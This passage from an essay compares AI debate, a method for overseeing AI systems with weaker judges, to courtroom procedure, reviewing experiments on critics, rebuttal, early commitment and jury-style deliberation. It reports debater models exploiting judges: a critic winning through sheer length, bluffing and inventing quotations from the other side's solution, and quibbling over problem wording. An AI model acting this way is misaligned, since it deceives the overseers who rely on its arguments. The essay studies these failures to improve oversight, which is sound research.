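With Bob present, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's answers didn't deteriorate in the same way. Her best score was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training that used the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The stability matters more than the small improvement in the best score, because without known answers a developer can't tell when a system has started to fool the judge and training should stop.

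The experiment also supports Frankel's doubt that better training would make lawyers more ethical while the rules rewarded winning. In some runs, the researchers told Bob to be an honest broker who confirmed correct solutions and criticised only real flaws. In others, they told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Both versions of Bob ended up equally adversarial. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, and he quibbled over the wording of the problems.

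The same pressure can also favour accuracy. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, but training led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, because correct answers won more often. An adversarial contest can therefore produce accurate answers from debaters who aren't trying to be honest, as defenders of partisan trials have always claimed. But this result came from mathematics, where a determined judge can check a step, and the judge was only moderately weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues warn that sound reasoning may be much harder to distinguish from plausible nonsense in subjects without definite answers.

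The benefit also depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early trials without a limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms, their length impressed the judge, and he won almost every time. The researchers solved this with a limit of up to 150 words, but acknowledge that it may stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose such restrictions. Courts also control what advocates may say, but these researchers could measure what happened without a length limit.

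### Testing courtroom devices one at a time

The best defense of the legal analogy is that it doesn't depend on trials being accurate overall. Even if verdicts depend on many things besides argument, lawyers may have discovered techniques that expose falsehoods, and AI developers could borrow them. For example, Wigmore's explanation of how cross-examination fills the gaps in a witness's account could be right however often American juries err.

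Some experimental evidence suggests that rebuttal helps judges decide correctly. In the science-fiction debates, judges could stop whenever they liked, and in a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped too soon. Some had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Others had changed their minds and ended the debate at once, so nobody could respond to their new reasoning. There were only about two dozen wrong decisions in all, so this evidence is only suggestive.

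The mathematics experiment tested rebuttal more directly by letting Alice answer Bob's criticism. With the ordinary judge, her reply made no difference. The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its written response to fifty words. Bob responded by bluffing, and sometimes invented quotations from Alice's solution. With this weaker judge, Alice's reply clearly helped, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the ordinary judge and no reply. Although she used capital letters and made accusations against Bob, her replies seem to have brought the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

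If this result holds more widely, rebuttal matters most when the judge can't check the claims independently. Many jurors are in that position when they listen to expert witnesses, and AI debate is meant for judges who are in it too.

Another device is to make each side commit itself early. A lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts his testimony, which makes it risky to change a story. Irving and colleagues tested something similar in 2018 with a judge program that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 74.4 per cent of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. When the liar also had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, the figure rose to 88.9 per cent. Part of the last increase may have come from the judge having to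 choose between two digits instead of ten. Still, the result supports the lawyers' belief that a lie is easier to expose when the liar can't adjust it.

Cross-examination is harder to transfer to AI debate. It works partly because a witness has memories, loyalties and a reputation, and because the questioner can ask about matters the witness didn't expect. An AI debater is more like an advocate than a witness. In the science-fiction and COVID-19 studies, the judge could question the debaters, a little as judges do in German courts, so AI debate may borrow from both the adversarial and the judge-led traditions.

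Juries are another source of ideas for AI debate, but early results don't favour having judges deliberate as jurors do. Carro and colleagues had groups of two to four people discuss a debate they had all read. Their individual accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. In a separate calculation, the researchers combined people's votes without discussion, giving more weight to confident judges. The accuracy of the group's decision rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it.

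Among AI judges, requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, largely because panels that had started with a correct majority sometimes gave it up. But discussion raised the accuracy of larger panels drawn from different AI models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The human groups talked for only three to ten minutes, far less than a real jury does, so the comparison with juries is loose. A legal system may also have good reasons to make jurors talk until they agree, such as making the verdict easier for the public to accept, while an AI developer who only wants the right answer may do better to count the votes.
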